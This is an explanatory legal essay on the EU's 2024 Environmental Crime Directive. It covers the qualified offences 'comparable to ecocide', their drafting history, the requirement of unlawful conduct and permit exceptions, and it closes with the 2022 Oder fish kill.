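# Offences comparable to ecocide in the EU's 2024 Environmental Crime Directive

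## How the Directive works and what it replaced

The Environmental Crime Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/1203 (European Parliament and Council, 2024), requires EU member states to treat serious breaches of environmental rules as crimes. It replaced a shorter 2008 directive on the same subject. One of its main innovations is a more serious class of offence for catastrophic damage, which, according to the preamble, can cover conduct comparable to "ecocide".

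The offences come in two tiers. Article 3(2) lists twenty underlying offences, including discharging pollutants into air, soil or water, shipping waste illegally, trading in protected species, selling goods linked to deforestation, and spoiling a habitat inside a protected site. Many of them require that the conduct cause, or be likely to cause, death, serious injury or substantial environmental damage. Illegal waste shipment need only involve more than a negligible quantity. Article 3(3) sets out the heavier tier. An intentional underlying offence becomes a "qualified criminal offence" if it destroys a habitat inside a protected site, or an ecosystem of considerable size or environmental value. It also becomes one if it causes widespread and substantial damage, either irreversible or long-lasting, to such an ecosystem or habitat or to the quality of air, soil or water. In continental criminal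 law, a "qualified" offence is an aggravated form of a basic offence.

A plant manager who knowingly lets toxic effluent into a river in breach of the plant's permit commits an underlying offence if the discharge is likely to do substantial damage to the water. If the discharge destroys the ecosystem of a large river, the same conduct is a qualified offence, and national law must provide a heavier penalty. However great the damage, the conduct that caused it must be listed in Article 3(2) to be either offence.

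### A law addressed to states

The EU legislates mainly through regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly to people and companies, while a directive sets a result that each member state must achieve by a deadline by writing its own national law, a step called transposition. The Directive is addressed to the member states, and its main provisions take the form "Member States shall ensure". Prosecutors therefore bring charges under the French, Polish or Spanish statute that transposes it, because they cannot charge anyone under the Directive itself. Cases are heard in national courts under national rules of procedure.

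If a state transposes the Directive late or badly, its prosecutors cannot rely on the Directive itself. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Criminal Proceedings Against Kolpinghuis Nijmegen BV* (1987) that a directive cannot of itself impose obligations on an individual, because under the treaty it binds only the states to which it is addressed. A directive therefore cannot determine or aggravate the criminal liability of people who contravene it unless a national law implements it. The Court applied this rule to water pollution in *Criminal proceedings against Luciano Arcaro* (1996), which arose from a prosecution in Vicenza over discharges of cadmium.

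The rule also protects defendants when a state's law exists but is too mild. *Berlusconi* (2005) concerned a set of Italian prosecutions for false accounting whose defendants included Silvio Berlusconi. In 2002, Italy rewrote the offence, cutting the maximum limitation period from seven and a half years to four and a half and exempting misstatements that changed pre-tax results by no more than 5% or net assets by no more than 1%. The Italian courts asked whether such a lenient law satisfied the EU's company directives, which required appropriate penalties. The European Commission argued that the judges could set the new law aside and apply the one in force when the acts took place, so that liability would still come from national law. The Court disagreed, holding that the authorities could not rely on the directive against the accused if doing so would deprive the accused of the milder penalties.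 A commentary on the judgment, *Berlusconi at the European Court of Justice*, treats this part of it as a restatement of traditional case law.

If a member state leaves out an underlying offence or defines catastrophic damage too narrowly, its criminal courts cannot make up for the omission by convicting people for conduct that national law does not cover. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against the state before the Court of Justice, which can lead to fines, but a polluter who acted in the meantime still cannot be convicted.

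Individuals, by contrast, can rely on an untransposed directive in their defence once its deadline has passed. In *Criminal proceedings against Tullio Ratti* (1979), the head of an Italian firm had labelled solvents as an EU directive prescribed. An older Italian law, which Italy should have amended by December 1974, required more. The Court ruled that Italy could not punish him over the solvents. He had also labelled varnishes in line with a second directive, but he could not rely on that one because its deadline had not yet passed.

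*Ratti* also illustrates the difference between full and minimum harmonisation. The solvents directive fixed the rules completely, so Italy could not demand stricter labels. The Environmental Crime Directive sets only "minimum rules". States may add offences under Article 3(5), and the preamble lets them keep or adopt stricter criminal law generally, including criminal liability for public bodies, which the Directive leaves out. Pereira (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the New EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024/1203*, points out that the Directive's list contains no separate offence of causing a forest fire, of illegal fishing or of fraud in the carbon market. A state can enact such offences, but the Directive does not oblige other states to do the same.

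### The power to legislate on crime

The EU has only the powers that its treaties give it, and national governments were slow to give it any over criminal law. Before December 2009, the European Community made environmental law, while national governments decided on criminal justice cooperation among themselves under a separate "third pillar" of the Union. In January 2003 the Council, where those governments vote, used the third pillar to adopt a measure requiring criminal penalties for environmental offences. The Commission challenged the measure in court, arguing that the Community should have acted instead.

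The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Directive 2008/99/EC* (2020) explains how two subsequent judgments shaped the next law. In case C-176/03 (13 September 2005), the Court sided with the Commission, ruling that the Community could require criminal-law measures where they were essential to full compliance with its rules in one of its own policy areas. In case C-440/05 (23 October 2007), which concerned pollution from ships, the Court added that the Community could not set the type and level of criminal penalties.

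When the second ruling came, the Commission had already proposed an environmental crime directive. The draft set minimum maximum penalties, which are the lowest levels at which national law may cap a sentence or fine. These were five years in prison for the gravest offences and, for companies, fines of between €300,000 and €750,000 depending on the offence. The Commission removed them all, and the directive adopted in November 2008 required only "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties.

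The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, abolished the pillars and included a criminal-law power in Article 83 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 83(1) covers a list of especially serious cross-border crimes, including terrorism, drug trafficking, money laundering and computer crime. Environmental crime is not on the list, and adding it would require a unanimous Council and the European Parliament's consent. The Directive is instead based on Article 83(2), which writes the Court's 2005 reasoning into the treaty and drops the limit the Court set in 2007. Article 83(2) allows directives to set minimum rules on both offences and penalties in any policy area the EU has already harmonised, if common criminal rules prove essential to making the policy effective.

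The first condition is easy to meet for the environment, because the EU has legislated on water, air, soil, waste, chemicals and wildlife since the 1970s. The 2008 directive alone listed 72 EU laws in its annexes. The condition also affects what the EU can criminalise. Pereira observes that Article 83(2) ties the criminal-law power to the implementation of a Union policy, and that every offence in the Directive remains linked to breaches of other EU environmental law. The second condition requires a judgment about evidence, which the European Parliament and Council based on the finding that existing penalties, in the 2008 directive and in the rest of environmental law, had not secured compliance.

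Article 83(3) gives each government an emergency brake. A member of the Council who considers that a draft would affect fundamental aspects of its country's criminal justice system can ask for the draft to go to the European Council, made up of heads of state or government. This suspends the legislative procedure. If the leaders reach consensus within four months, the draft returns to the Council and the procedure resumes. If they do not, at least nine member states may go ahead among themselves. Environmental directives under Article 83(2) normally pass by qualified majority, so without the brake a government could be outvoted on its own criminal code.

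### The 2008 directive in practice

The 2008 directive contained nine offences. Three covered pollution and dangerous installations or materials, two covered waste, three covered wildlife and habitats, and one covered substances that deplete the ozone layer. The directive had no rules on investigation, training, data or cooperation between states. The European Commission reviewed the directive's record from 2011 to 2019 and found that it had given member states a common set of offences, but that penalties still differed greatly.

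For serious damage to a protected habitat, the median maximum prison term was five years. Some states capped prison terms at five years or less for certain of the nine offences. For some offences, Austria, Bulgaria and Greece allowed up to twenty years, and Malta and the Netherlands allowed life. The maximum fine for a company was €441,000 in Romania and €58.4 million in Czechia. Many states had raised their penalties after 2008, but unevenly, and the Commission concluded that the gaps seemed to have widened.

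There is much less evidence on convictions. The Commission obtained figures from 17 member states and plotted those from six for the decade after 2008. Convictions rose in Spain and, less steeply, in Portugal. They fell in Germany and Croatia and hardly changed in Czechia and Latvia. These series do not all measure the same thing. Most of the Spanish convictions were for planning and land-use offences, which the directive may not cover, and the Portuguese data may include forest fires. Czechia dealt with 99% of environmental violations through administrative law, so very few reached its criminal courts.

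The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)851* (2021), which accompanied its proposal for a new directive, states that the number of cases successfully investigated and sentenced had "remained very low" over ten years. That may well be right, but the number can't be turned into a rate because the total number of environmental crimes is unknown. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the Directive 2008/99/EC* (2020) also states that poor data made a full picture of national enforcement impossible. A low count could reflect poor detection, a preference for administrative fines, or courts that dismiss cases. Better evidence of weak enforcement comes from a separate round of peer reviews by the Council, which found shortcomings at one or more points of the enforcement chain in every member state.

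Views differed on whether penalties needed to be higher. About 65% of respondents to the Commission's public consultation thought the penalties in their country were too weak to deter. Police and judicial practitioners tended to think the available penalties were sufficient in theory but that judges did not use them. According to a 2019 report by Finland's Council presidency, national governments preferred help with practical enforcement to further harmonisation of penalties. A case from Nantes suggests that prison terms and fines alone can also understate the punishment. In 2019 a court there sentenced traffickers in glass eels to two years in prison and fines of €5,000 to €30,000, which looks mild for a lucrative trade, but the authorities also confiscated assets worth €700,000.

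The better argument for writing penalty levels into EU law is about their effect on member states rather than on offenders. After a 2013 study identified inadequate penalties, the European Commission opened informal proceedings against nine member states. Six raised their penalties, and the Commission accepted the explanations of the other three. It saw no chance of winning a formal infringement case, because the existing requirement for "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties gave the Court no figure to measure a national law against. The 2024 Directive sets figures for prison terms and company fines. It also responds to the practitioners' complaint by requiring states to provide trained staff, resources and investigative tools, but these duties are worded far more loosely ("sufficient", "appropriate") and will be harder to enforce.

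### Timetable and territory

Negotiations took a little over two years, and several of the Directive's deadlines still lie ahead.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 16 November 2023 | Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agree on a text |
| 27 February 2024 | The Parliament approves it by 499 votes to 100, with 23 abstentions |
| 26 March 2024 | The Council adopts it |
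| 11 April 2024 | The Parliament and the Council sign the Directive |
| 20 May 2024 | The Directive enters into force |
| 21 May 2026 | Deadline for transposition |
| 21 May 2027 | Deadline for national strategies on environmental crime and for a common format for statistics |
| 21 May 2028 | Deadline for the Commission's report on whether states have complied |
| 21 May 2031 | Deadline for the Commission's evaluation of the Directive's impact and of the need to update the list of offences |

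Pereira counts 25 governments in favour in the Council, while O'Meara (2025), in *The European Union, Environmental Crime and Ecocide*, counts 24. The lower figure must be correct, since only 25 of the 27 member states took part and Germany abstained.

In a state that missed the May 2026 deadline, prosecutors can use only the older national law until the new one is in force. Comparable figures on convictions will take longer, because the Commission has to publish its first statistical report three years after it settles the common format, or about 2030 if it uses all the time allowed.

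Denmark and Ireland are the only member states not bound by the Directive or its deadlines. Protocols to the EU treaties exempt them from new measures on criminal justice, although Ireland may choose to join individual ones. Both remain bound by the 2008 directive, because the Community adopted it as environmental law, which the exemptions do not cover. That directive contains nine offences but sets no penalty levels and has no tier of more serious offences for catastrophic damage.

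## What "comparable to ecocide" means

The word "ecocide" appears only once in the Directive, in recital 21, and in none of its thirty articles. The recital describes the catastrophic damage that turns an underlying offence into a qualified one. According to its last sentence, qualified offences "can encompass conduct comparable to 'ecocide'", which some national laws already cover and which "is being discussed in international fora".

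Recitals explain the purpose of a law and help courts to interpret it, but only the articles are binding. Member states must therefore enact the heavier tier of offences in Article 3(3), but they can do so without using the word "ecocide". A national parliament could comply by extending its existing environmental offences with a paragraph on catastrophic damage.

The Directive says that qualified offences "can encompass" conduct comparable to ecocide, which means that some will resemble ecocide and others will not. It does not define ecocide, so it gives no standard for the comparison. The reference to ecocide does not help a judge decide whether a poisoned estuary, for example, meets Article 3(3), because the test is the damage described in that article.

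Fishing is a clearer example of a recital's limited effect. According to recital 8, certain intentional breaches of EU fishing rules should be crimes. The Parliament had proposed an offence for serious infringements of those rules, but negotiators deleted it and kept only the recital, which does not require any state to create a fishing offence.

### How the word moved during the negotiations

Three working papers record the drafting. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a table dated 5 May 2023, sets out the opening positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council side by side. A second Council table, dated 11 November 2023, adds a column for draft agreements. The Council circulated the final compromise in a third paper on 1 December.

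| Text | What the word was attached to | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, December 2021 | An aggravating circumstance | "including in cases comparable to ecocide" |
| Council position, December 2022 | An aggravating circumstance | "including in cases comparable to ecocide" |
| Parliament position, April 2023 | A crime "of particular gravity" | "covering ecocide" |
| Draft of 11 November 2023 | A qualified offence | "includes cases comparable to ecocide" |
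| Compromise of 1 December 2023 | A qualified offence | "includes cases comparable to ecocide" |
| Adopted Directive, 2024 | Qualified offences | "can encompass conduct comparable to 'ecocide'" |

The Commission first used the word "ecocide" in a recital about sentencing. Substantial damage to an entire ecosystem, if irreversible or long-lasting, was to be an aggravating circumstance, which allows a judge to impose a heavier sentence for the same offence. The recital gave ecocide as an example of how severe such damage could be. The Council kept this wording and added the outright destruction of an ecosystem. It also loosened the obligation by requiring each state to provide for at least one of the listed aggravating circumstances, so a state could have chosen another and left ecosystems out.

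The Parliament proposed a much broader offence, covering "any conduct" that unlawfully and intentionally caused, or was likely to cause, death, serious harm to health or substantial environmental damage, whether or not the conduct was on the list of specific offences. States would have had to treat the conduct as an offence of particular gravity if the damage was "severe and widespread, or severe and long-term, or severe and irreversible". The provision also applied to serious negligence. Even in this proposal, the word "ecocide" appeared only in a recital, but the wording was stronger because it described the graver crime as "covering ecocide".

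According to the same recital, the United Nations was "currently working on an official international definition" of ecocide. This overstated the UN's involvement. The best-known definition came from a panel convened by a private foundation, and Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa did not propose it to the members of the International Criminal Court until September 2024. The adopted text refers only to discussion in "international fora".

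The Parliament's offence was part of a broader effort to make environmental crime depend less on the permits and regulations of administrative law. In its version of recital 3, shown in the Council of the EU's May table, the Parliament called for environmental criminal law to become "a tool that is separate from administrative law". In another recital, it announced "an autonomous offence of environmental crime". By November, the draft agreement contained neither passage. Negotiators had replaced the first with a sentence calling the "complementarity" of criminal and administrative law crucial.

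The ecocide passages were still open on 11 November, five days before the deal. The Council's working party on criminal law had proposed the eventual solution, a "qualified offence", on 8 November, and the Commission had suggested changes over the next two days. As the Council of the EU's table shows, this draft gave the Parliament a separate tier for the gravest damage. It dropped the coverage of "any conduct", the extension to negligence and the alternative damage tests. The Commission's cautious phrase "comparable to ecocide" replaced the Parliament's "covering ecocide", but it was now attached to a stronger legal device than the Commission had proposed.

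Forest fires had a similar history. The Parliament sought an offence of causing a forest fire or significantly damaging more than one hectare of forest. The Commission offered its own version, but the Council refused, arguing that there was no legal basis in EU law for protecting forests as such through a criminal law directive. The Commission disagreed. The offence was dropped, but by 1 December "large-scale forest fires" had appeared in the ecocide recital as an example of a catastrophic result. This looks like a consolation for the Parliament. Someone who starts such a fire commits a qualified offence only if the conduct also fits an underlying offence, such as significantly damaging a habitat in a protected site.

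The compromise that the Council of the EU circulated in December still used the verb "includes", and the two institutions had left room only for revision by their lawyer-linguists, who check a law's drafting and its consistency across languages. The adopted text instead has "can encompass" and puts ecocide in quotation marks. Since lawyer-linguists are not supposed to alter substance, the difference is weak evidence of a political retreat. The new verb is also more accurate, because "includes" could suggest that every case comparable to ecocide falls within the tier, and Article 3(3) does not reach that far. The revision also clarified the article by splitting it into two points. The December version could be read as covering the "destruction" of air quality, whereas the adopted one applies destruction only to ecosystems and protected habitats.

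The Parliament and the Council, where Germany abstained, held their final votes on the whole directive, so neither vote measures support for the ecocide wording.

### The panel definition and Article 3(3)

An Independent Expert Panel of lawyers drafted the definition of ecocide that most campaigners have in mind, which dates from June 2021. The Stop Ecocide Foundation, which campaigns to make ecocide an international crime, convened the panel. The post on qualified offences at internationallaw.blog quotes the definition and compares it with the Directive. Under the definition, the acts must be "unlawful or wanton", and the person must know that they carry "a substantial likelihood" of environmental damage that is "severe and either widespread or long-term". An act is wanton if the person shows "reckless disregard" for damage that would be "clearly excessive in relation to the social and economic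 benefits anticipated".

The Parliament's text of 2023 lies between this definition and the article that the legislators adopted.

| | Panel definition (2021) | Parliament's graver offence (2023) | Article 3(3) (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Unlawful, or lawful but wanton | "Any conduct"; the basic offence had to be unlawful | Unlawful and listed in Article 3(2) |
| Risk or result | Risk: a substantial likelihood of damage is enough | Result: the damage must happen | Result: the damage must happen |
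| Damage test | Alternative: severe, and either widespread or long-term | Alternative: severe, and widespread, long-term or irreversible | Destruction; or cumulative: substantial, widespread, and either irreversible or long-lasting |
| What is damaged | The environment | Air, soil, water, biodiversity, ecosystem services and functions, animals or plants | An ecosystem of considerable size or environmental value, a habitat in a protected site, or the quality of air, soil or water |
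| Mental element | Knowledge of a substantial likelihood | Intention or serious negligence | Intention, which states may extend to conditional intent |
| Form | Free-standing crime | Free-standing crime | Aggravated form of an underlying offence |

The difference over lawful conduct matters most, because much large-scale damage comes from activities that governments allow. Suppose a mining company strips a rare landscape for a small profit while complying with a valid permit and all other environmental rules. A prosecutor applying the panel definition could argue that the damage was clearly excessive for so little benefit. Under the Directive, there would be no underlying offence. However, under Article 3(1), a permit gives no protection if it was obtained by fraud or corruption, or if it manifestly breaches substantive legal requirements.

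Whether an offence requires actual damage or only a risk of it determines when the crime is complete. If a contractor knowingly dumps a load of pesticide into a river and emergency crews contain it in time, the contractor may already have committed ecocide as the panel defines it. Under the Directive, the same act would be an underlying offence, because substantial damage was likely, but not a qualified offence.

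An oil slick that fouls a long stretch of coast and clears within two years could meet the damage tests in the panel definition of ecocide by causing severe and widespread damage. Under Article 3(3), the prosecutor would also have to prove that the damage was irreversible or long-lasting, unless the oil had destroyed an ecosystem or protected habitat.

Internationallaw.blog concludes that the qualified offence is narrower than the panel's crime because of its requirement of unlawful conduct, its damage threshold and its mental element. This is broadly right but overstated on two points. The blog's summary of Article 3(3) omits destruction, for which a prosecutor need not separately prove wide or lasting damage. It also treats conditional intent as absent from the Directive, although recital 26 lets states treat offenders as acting intentionally if they accept the likelihood of the damage.

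The Directive may be wider than the panel definition in one respect. Article 3(3) sets no minimum size for a habitat in a protected site, so the deliberate and illegal destruction of a few hectares of protected dune could be a qualified offence. Few people would call that ecocide, and it might well not be "severe" enough to meet the panel definition. Qualified offences and ecocide overlap, but neither category contains the other, so the legislators had good reason to write "comparable".

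The qualified discharge offence is the closest match to ecocide. Most underlying offences depend on a particular EU law, such as the rules on mercury or ship recycling, but Article 3(2)(a) covers any unlawful discharge of materials, energy or radiation into air, soil or water that causes or is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial environmental damage. The blog describes it as the backbone of EU environmental criminal law. It is close to a general crime of pollution, though the discharge must still breach EU environmental law or national rules implementing it.

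### Qualified offences and aggravating circumstances

The three legal forms considered in the negotiations would lead to different trials. Suppose a factory manager knowingly and illegally releases waste that destroys the ecosystem of a large lake. If the damage were only an aggravating circumstance, the court would convict the manager of illegal discharge and could then increase the sentence because of the damage. With a qualified offence, the prosecutor charges a graver offence and must prove the catastrophic damage as part of it. National law must set a maximum sentence of at least eight years in prison for the graver offence, compared with at least five for the discharge alone. With a free-standing crime of ecocide, the prosecutor would not need to show that the release was one of the twenty listed offences.

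Negotiators did not always distinguish aggravating circumstances from aggravated offences. In the Council of the EU's November table, the Commission suggests separating the two more clearly. Recital 40 of the adopted text explains that aggravating circumstances either allow a more severe sentence for the same offence or allow several offences to count together.

Article 8(a) keeps the Commission's original idea without the word "ecocide". It covers an offence that caused "the destruction of, or irreversible or long-lasting substantial damage to, an ecosystem". This is the first of eight circumstances in the article, which also include the use of forged documents, previous convictions for similar offences and the destruction of evidence. States must ensure that courts can treat "one or more" of the eight as aggravating, so a state can choose others and omit this one. Even where this circumstance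 applies, the judge decides whether to increase the sentence.

Article 8 ends with a rule that point (a) does not apply to qualified offences. Without this rule, a court could count the same damage to an ecosystem twice, first to convict the defendant of a qualified offence and then to lengthen the sentence.

Article 8(a) is left with the cases that Article 3(3) does not cover. Some involve an ecosystem of ordinary size and value, or lasting damage that did not spread far. Others involve serious negligence, and these are probably the most important in practice because, as internationallaw.blog observes, people rarely cause ecological disasters on purpose. A plant operator whose serious negligence destroys a river ecosystem commits no qualified offence under the Directive, because qualified offences must be intentional. If national law includes the circumstance in Article 8(a), however, the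 court can take the destruction into account when sentencing the operator for the negligent offence. Although the ecocide label moved from Article 8(a) to Article 3(3), Article 8(a) may therefore apply to more real disasters.

### A breakthrough or a borrowed label?

Campaigners for an ecocide crime have called the Directive a breakthrough. A post on Internationallaw.blog makes a similar case in legal terms. According to the post, the preamble makes qualified offences "correspond to" the crime of ecocide, and EU countries must introduce "a new category of ecocide-level offences". The post also credits the Directive with preparing the ground for a future international crime.

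The recital says only that the offences "can encompass conduct comparable to" ecocide, so "correspond to" is too strong. The drafting history supports the campaigners better than the recital does. In the Council's 2022 position, ecocide illustrated an aggravating circumstance that a state could leave out of its law. In the adopted Directive, it illustrates a tier of offences that all 25 participating states must enact, with heavier penalties for people and companies. The change also makes it politically easier for a government to go further, since it can present a national crime of ecocide as a natural way to carry out EU law.

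Critics see Article 3(3) as a heavier penalty tier with the ecocide label attached, and they are right that it changes only the punishment. Every qualified offence is by definition already an underlying offence under Article 3(2), so Article 3(3) prohibits nothing new. The panel definition would go further by making some lawful conduct criminal, and the Parliament's proposal would have covered unlawful conduct outside the Article 3(2) list.

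The Directive's penalties also rank these offences below the most serious ones. It requires a maximum sentence of at least ten years for a discharge that kills one person, but at least eight for one that destroys a large ecosystem without killing anyone. This ranking is hard to reconcile with campaigners' aim of placing ecocide beside genocide and crimes against humanity. Critics of France's 2021 ecocide law raised a related objection, accusing the legislature of "trivialising" ecocide by making it a *délit*, the middle of three classes of offence in French law, rather than a *crime*, the gravest.

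The label also achieves little of what campaigners want. They argue for a named crime partly because a conviction for ecocide would express a condemnation that a conviction for pollution does not. But the Directive allows a state to call the offence aggravated water pollution, and its courts would then record the conviction under that name. The government could still cite recital 21 as proof that it had acted on ecocide.

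The critics describe the law more accurately, but they understate the obligation it contains. Every state would have exactly the same duties under Article 3(3) even if the legislators had deleted the ecocide sentence from recital 21. But if they had kept that sentence and left the damage as an aggravating circumstance, states could have ignored it.

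## The requirement that the conduct be unlawful

A qualified offence is an underlying offence that caused catastrophic damage, and every underlying offence involves a breach of environmental law. In a river pollution case, the prosecutor must therefore show that the discharge was illegal and that it fits one of the entries in Article 3(2) before the court considers how much damage it did to the river.

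Under Article 3(1) of the Directive, conduct is unlawful if it breaches an EU law that contributes to one of the Union's environmental objectives, which include protecting human health and using natural resources prudently. It is also unlawful if it breaches a national law, a regulation or an authority's decision that gives effect to such an EU law. A permit can be such a decision, so a factory that exceeds a limit in its permit can act unlawfully even if no statute mentions that limit. Under recital 9, it does not matter which treaty power the EU used to pass the law, so a transport or internal-market measure counts if it serves an environmental objective. Failing to act can also be unlawful. For example, under recital 7, a company may commit an offence by neglecting a legal duty to maintain a waste reservoir.

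The 2008 directive relied instead on a closed list of EU laws in its annexes. Legislators could have amended that directive as they passed new environmental laws but, as Pereira notes, they never did. The new definition needs no such updating, but it leaves out purely national rules. If a member state protects a type of landscape that no EU law protects, a developer who illegally bulldozes it has not acted unlawfully in the Directive's sense, though the state is free to make this a crime under its own law.

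### The entries in Article 3(2)

Many breaches of environmental law are not underlying offences, because the conduct must also match one of the twenty lettered points of Article 3(2). These points fall into four broad groups.

| Type | Points | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution and dangerous substances or products | (a) to (d), (i), (l), (s), (t) | Discharging pollutants into a river or the sea; releasing fluorinated greenhouse gases |
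| Waste | (f) to (h) | Dumping hazardous waste; breaking the rules on ship recycling |
| Projects and installations | (e), (j), (k) | Carrying out a project without development consent; running a dangerous plant illegally |
| Water, wildlife and habitats | (m) to (r) | Pumping out too much groundwater; trading in protected species |

For some entries, including those on ship recycling and fluorinated gases, the prosecutor need not show any harm or likelihood of harm. Pereira calls these "abstract endangerment offences".

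The entries also differ in how closely they depend on a particular EU law. Point (k) covers only oil and gas installations within the scope of the offshore safety directive. The general discharge offence in point (a) is not limited to one law, and under recital 15 it extends to heat, light and underwater noise. Point (b) is only slightly more restricted. It covers selling a product in breach of an environmental protection requirement, if the combined use of the product by several people causes pollution. Recital 17 confines this to requirements in areas of EU law with environmental aims, so a seller who breaks only a workplace-safety rule does not commit the offence.

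Pereira counts 21 offences by treating point (r), on invasive alien species, as two. One half of the point covers breaches of the EU's general restrictions on these species, and the other covers breaches of permit conditions for using them. There is a case for separating them, since states must punish serious negligence only in the second situation. But point (f), on waste, also has two halves, and Pereira counts it as one. The total is a matter of convention and doesn't change member states' duties.

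Some changes in EU law extend the listed offences without any amendment of the Directive. If the EU tightens its rules on mercury, for example, breaches of the new rules fall under point (d). But if the EU outlaws a new type of conduct that no point covers, the legislators should, according to recital 23, amend the Directive to include it. The 2008 annexes included the EU law on releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment, but Pereira points out that none of the new offences refers to it. A prosecutor would have to bring an illegal release under a more general offence, perhaps by arguing that a living organism is one of the "materials or substances" in point (a).

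### When a permit protects its holder

Much industrial pollution takes place under permits that allow factories, mines and sewage works to discharge set amounts of specified pollutants. According to Faure's *The Creation of an Autonomous Environmental Crime* (2024), the 2008 directive's definition of unlawfulness ruled out criminal liability for anyone who complied with a permit.

The 2024 Directive keeps this protection but makes exceptions. A permit is no defence if its holder used fraud, corruption, extortion or coercion to get it, or if its terms are "in manifest breach of relevant substantive legal requirements". Faure doubts that investigators will often be able to prove fraud, and expects the exception for manifest breach to matter more. That exception was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but emerged from debate in the Parliament and negotiations with the Council.

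The exception is narrow, because Recital 10 defines a manifest breach as an "obvious and substantial" one and excludes breaches of procedure and defects in minor elements of a permit. A permit granted without a legally required public consultation still protects its holder, since the defect is procedural. But if the authority allows a plant to release a substance that EU law bans outright, the breach is substantive and obvious from the law itself.

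The cases in between are harder. For example, an authority may have granted a permit because it wrongly predicted that a river would dilute a discharge to a safe level. The permit may then conflict with the legal duty to protect the river, which is a substantive requirement, but the company can plausibly argue that the conflict was not obvious at the time. Recital 10 supports the company, since it leaves authorities, rather than operators, responsible for ensuring that permits are lawful.

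The holder of a lawful permit can still face prosecution for breaking its conditions, or for breaching other legal obligations that the permit does not cover. Under recital 11, these include obligations to follow the rules on amending, updating and renewing permits. A mining company that doubles a mine's output under an old permit may be acting unlawfully if the law required it to apply for a new one.

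The Directive does less about the authorities that issue bad permits. Recital 28 expresses particular concern about officials who vote for illegal licences, deliberately omit inspections or stay silent about breaches. But the Directive contains no offence specifically for such officials. One who knowingly helped a polluter might still be liable for aiding and abetting, which Article 4 requires states to punish.

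### Dependence on administrative law

Lawyers disagree about how far these exceptions free environmental crime from administrative law, the permits, limits and official decisions that authorities use to regulate industry. Faure calls the exception for manifest breach "revolutionary" for most member states because it opens the way to a truly "autonomous" environmental crime, one that does not depend on a breach of administrative provisions and for which compliance with them is no defence. In a longer article, *The EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024* (2024), Faure argues that the Directive has already created such crimes "de facto".

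The general discharge offence in Article 3(2)(a) is the other candidate for a free-standing crime. However, the 2008 directive already contained a similar offence, and point (a), like every other entry, covers only unlawful conduct.

Pereira finds no autonomous offences in either directive, noting that footnotes, cross-references and sub-paragraphs still tie every listed offence to other EU laws. Close (2024), an international lawyer, also concludes that the Directive does not create a general, autonomous environmental crime. O'Meara notes that views differ, but suggests that the permit exception could have as much impact as the offences comparable to ecocide, depending on how member states implement it.

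Pereira and Faure disagree partly about what "autonomous" means. For Pereira, an autonomous offence would punish breaches of national environmental law whether or not the offender had also broken EU law. Faure is mainly concerned with whether a permit should decide guilt. On the substance, Pereira's description is more accurate. A permit stops protecting its holder only if it was obtained by improper means or manifestly breaches "legal requirements", and in the second case the prosecutor must still identify a rule that the permit breaches. A criminal court can therefore disregard a manifestly unlawful permit, but it is still bound by environmental law. If the legislature sets a pollution limit too high, or sets none, the permit may not breach any rule.

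Several offences depend on whether the conduct was likely to cause damage, and administrative standards are also relevant to proving this. The factors listed in Article 3(7) for assessing that likelihood include whether the operator lacked a required permit and by how much a discharge exceeded a legal limit.

There are good reasons for this dependence. The principle of legality requires criminal law to be clear enough that people can know in advance what is a crime. A plant manager can check discharges against a limit in milligrams per litre, but would get little guidance from a ban on "substantial damage to an ecosystem". A permit also records a public authority's decision to accept a certain amount of pollution, usually because the activity has benefits. It would be unfair for one part of the state to imprison people for doing what another part had authorised, and criminal judges are not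 well placed to remake regulatory decisions.

Faure welcomes the permit exception but thinks that states cannot simply copy the words "manifest breach of relevant substantive legal requirements" into their criminal codes, and need to define them specifically enough to satisfy the legality principle. Faure does not offer such a definition in the shorter article.

The drawback of requiring unlawful conduct is that environmental devastation goes unpunished if the law allowed the conduct that caused it. Authorities sometimes grant permits on poor information or under political pressure, or approve many discharges one by one without considering their combined effects. The panel's definition of ecocide would allow a prosecutor to charge a lawful act if it was "wanton". Under the Directive, prosecutors can charge the narrowest range of conduct in the countries with the weakest regulation, except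 where EU law itself sets a clear limit.

### The Oder fish kill of 2022

The Oder rises in Czechia, crosses western Poland and forms part of the border between Poland and Germany. In the summer of 2022, about 360 tonnes of fish died in the river, and the ecological damage extended along 500 kilometres. *An EU analysis of the ecological disaster in the Oder River* (Free, Van de Bund and colleagues, 2023) concluded that a toxic algal bloom had almost certainly killed the fish. The species, *Prymnesium parvum* or "golden algae", normally lives in brackish water, but the Oder had become salty enough for it to multiply. Drought, warm water, slow flow and high levels of nitrogen and phosphorus contributed, but salt was the main trigger.

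Some of the salt probably came from industry, though the exact source remained unclear. At a monitoring station in Frankfurt (Oder), the water's electrical conductivity, which rises with its salt content, began to climb on 1 August and soon nearly doubled. Free and colleagues considered such a rapid rise much more typical of a pollution incident than of an unlucky combination of weather conditions. Polish tests found the highest conductivity in the Gliwice Canal, which joins the upper Oder, along with high levels of sulphate, a known marker of mine drainage. The German authorities estimated that between 5 and 15 August the river carried 23,500 tonnes more sodium chloride past Hohenwutzen, near the border, than it would have at the 4 August level.

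At least some of the salty discharges were legal. The Polish investigation identified 42 permits for discharging treated wastewater declared to contain chlorides and sulphates. According to Euronews (2023), the Polish government insisted that all regulations had been followed and blamed the heat and drought. But MIA (2022) reported that Poland's water authority had found 282 illegal discharge points by 23 August 2022, and that the police were involved in 57 of these cases.

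A later audit by NIK, Poland's Supreme Audit Office, describes what the permits allowed. *Silesian coal mines contaminate Polish rivers, in compliance with water law permits* reports that the region's mines discharged more than 733 million cubic metres of saline water between 2020 and 2023, 36% of it into the Oder basin. On average, the water was saltier than the Baltic Sea. Only eight permits set chloride and sulphate limits that complied with the national ordinance on substances particularly hazardous to water. Of the permits that NIK audited, 64% described measures to reduce the harm from the discharges only vaguely, and 36% specified none.

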